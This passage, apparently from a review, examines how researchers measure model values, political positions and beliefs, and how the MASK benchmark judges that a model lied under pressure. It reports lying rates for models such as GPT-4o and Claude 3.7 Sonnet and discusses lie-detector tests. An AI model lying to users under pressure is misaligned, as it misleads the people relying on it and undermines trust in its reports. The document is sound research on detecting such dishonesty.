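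The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers judged consistency by different standards. Moore and colleagues mostly measured whether a model stayed on the same side of an issue, and compared its consistency with that of individual people. Khan and colleagues compared shifts along a scale with the differences between national averages, which are small. On a four-point scale, each step is worth 0.33, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on 35% of the questions would exceed their threshold, even if it moved only from "strongly agree" to "agree". Such a model could reliably favour women's rights, but it would still be a mistake to say that its values were closer to Germany's than to Brazil's.

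In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore says people should not ascribe values to models on controversial topics because their answers are so inconsistent. That seems right for a simple claim such as "the model supports euthanasia". But the human participants were also inconsistent about euthanasia, and few would conclude that they had no values about it. Part of the measured inconsistency also comes from comparing answers to different questions. Someone can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and oppose legalising it without contradicting herself.

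More recent work suggests that comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios with two legitimate options, and asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0. Each model's repeated answers agreed 91.7% to 100% of the time. Yet the models chose the more secular or liberal option in 80% of answers when judging someone else's behaviour, and in only 57% when acting on a user's behalf. The ranking of the models changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, though some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

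The study's design leaves another explanation open. The secular or liberal option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a simple check of the wording could identify it, and the main experiment never swapped the order. A model that always chose the second option would have scored as secular and liberal every time.

### Political positions under counterargument

In tests of political opinion, too, individual answers vary while overall tendencies stay stable. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on real parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt sometimes changed the votes of smaller models but rarely those of larger ones, and each model's overall political leaning stayed much the same. Stability also depends on the issue. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency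 in Large Language Models* that models tended to support a side in an international dispute when the prompt was in that side's language. But none of the prompting techniques they tried changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

An experiment tested whether 12 models keep such positions when presented with an argument. It used 19 statements about economic policy from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, such as the claim that protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade. The researchers recorded whether each model agreed with a statement, then presented it again with an argument for or against it. They counted the original position as a true belief if the model kept it and as a pretended one if the model changed it. By this standard, 52% of the positions of left-leaning models were pretended, compared with 42% for right-leaning models.

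The models repeated the test while playing left-wing and right-wing characters. A model counted as consistent on a topic if it defended a position at least once and never defended the opposite position in another role. The models were consistent on 11 to 18 of the 19 topics (58% to 95%).

The researchers also asked the model for several answers to each statement and calculated their semantic entropy. The model was more likely to later give up positions with higher entropy (AUC up to 0.78).

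This is useful evidence that varied answers and weak positions go together, but "pretended" is the wrong word for what the test detected. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument was not pretending before. She may have held the view sincerely with a credence of 0.6. Developers could also train a model to defend a position against every argument without that position affecting anything else the model does. The test measures resistance to argument, and a fair test of belief would also check whether the model is more easily persuaded by good arguments than by bad ones.

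### How MASK decides that a model lied

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. If a model names Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club* and has no belief about who directed it, the model has made an error or a guess. Evaluators who want to measure lying therefore need to establish what the model believes.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone else will accept it as true. Their benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, most of which test the model in this way:

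1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write publicity for an organisation with something to hide.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers put a neutral question about the same fact to the model three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits the model to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

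If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, MASK records "no belief" and does not count the statement as a lie. This makes it less likely that an uncertain model is wrongly counted as lying. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, with or without pressure. A test that compared one neutral answer with one answer under pressure would wrongly count a lie half the time. Three neutral answers agree by chance 25% of the time, so requiring them to agree cuts the error rate to 12.5%. Requiring five neutral answers to agree cuts it to about 3%.

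The rule also discards some cases in which the model leans towards an answer. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, five independent answers all agree only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of such cases, MASK would record "no belief", which means only that the model did not pass a consistency test. The model might still have a steady and fairly high credence.

This choice affects the reported rates because scenarios without a belief stay in the total. For example, one model might show a belief in 60 of 100 scenarios and lie in 30 of those 60, while another shows a belief in all 100 and lies in 40. The first model's lying rate is then 30% and the second's is 40%. Among only the scenarios where the model has a belief, the first model's rate is 50% and the second's is still 40%.

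The published results suggest this matters in practice. They also include a stricter test, which repeats each pressure prompt ten times and counts a scenario as a lie if the model lies at least once.

| Model | Correct belief | Lied in a single attempt | Lied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 71.2% |
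| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.1% | 35.8% |

The tiny Llama model had the lowest lying rate, but it was openly honest in only 13.9% of scenarios. In another 73%, it avoided the question or showed no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60. When they excluded cases without a belief, the correlation weakened, and in the ten-attempt test it disappeared. Larger models therefore seem less honest partly because they have more beliefs to contradict.

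The ten-attempt results also show that lying depends on the scenario. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 26.6% chance of lying on each attempt, whatever the scenario, it would have lied at least once in about 95% of scenarios. It actually did so in 42.1%, which means it lied repeatedly in some scenarios and never in most.

Developers have begun to report both kinds of rate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an ordinary honesty score and a normalised one, which covers only cases where the evaluators could identify the model's knowledge. Its discussion uses the normalised score, which was about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

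Excluding cases without a belief still leaves some doubt about the rest. MASK elicits the belief in one conversation and the statement in another, so it assumes that the instance under pressure believes what the other instances said. To support this assumption, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offer new evidence, since it might change the model's belief. They also asked GPT-4o, in the same conversation as its answers, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the model may have been judging the text afresh rather than reporting what it believed when it wrote it. MASK also builds the intention to deceive into its scenarios and does not test for it separately.

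MASK can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks a single fact per scenario, while models often deceive the user about something else. This is a bigger problem for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie than for comparing models.

Other researchers set a stricter condition for belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly and consistently in five samples at a temperature of 1 when acting as its ordinary assistant. It labels a reply a lie if the model contradicts that answer while playing a character. This condition excludes most guesses, but it also excludes every false belief. A model playing a character also may not be lying if the user knows it is role-play, just as an actor isn't lying to an audience that knows it is watching a play. *Did you lie?* (2026)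 considers three kinds of evidence for belief: behaviour, internal states and beliefs that researchers have deliberately instilled. It does not claim that any one kind is enough.

### Evidence for "said", "usually says" and "believes"

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the verb in the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The model said X | One recorded answer, with the model version, full prompt and settings |
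| The model usually says X | Many answers from separate conversations, at the settings people use and in every format the claim covers |
| The model believes X | Agreement across wordings and related questions, decisions that fit X, and answers that withstand empty objections but respond to evidence |
| The model values X | Choices that favour X at some cost, with a neutral option available, in tasks that don't mention values as well as in surveys |
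| The model lied about X | Evidence that it believed otherwise in that conversation, and that it was trying to make someone accept X |

Even the claim that a model "usually says" something requires care. If a model names the same party in 20 out of 20 answers, its true rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. The claim also applies only to the formats the evaluator tried. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested usually blamed someone when asked for a verdict, but often gave only advice when not asked a specific question.

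Saying that a model "believes" something is harder to justify, because repetition supplies only a small part of the evidence. An evaluator could ask about a legal case in several wordings, reverse the order of the parties, and ask what settlement each side should accept. She could then object without giving a reason, and later add a fact that clearly favours one side. If the model's answers are consistent with each other, stay the same after the objection and change with the new fact, it has a stable state that functions much like a belief. Evidence that this state exists inside the model and affects its decisions would strengthen the case. A sceptic such as Shanahan could still decline to call it a belief, so a careful report would say which tests the model passed.

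The evaluator may also find that the model has a credence, or degree of belief, rather than an outright belief. If the model consistently puts the first party's chances at about 60% and accepts settlements to match, she can report that it leans slightly towards that party. If she only has 14 answers for one party and 6 for the other at temperature 0, she can report the count but can't treat it as a 70% credence.
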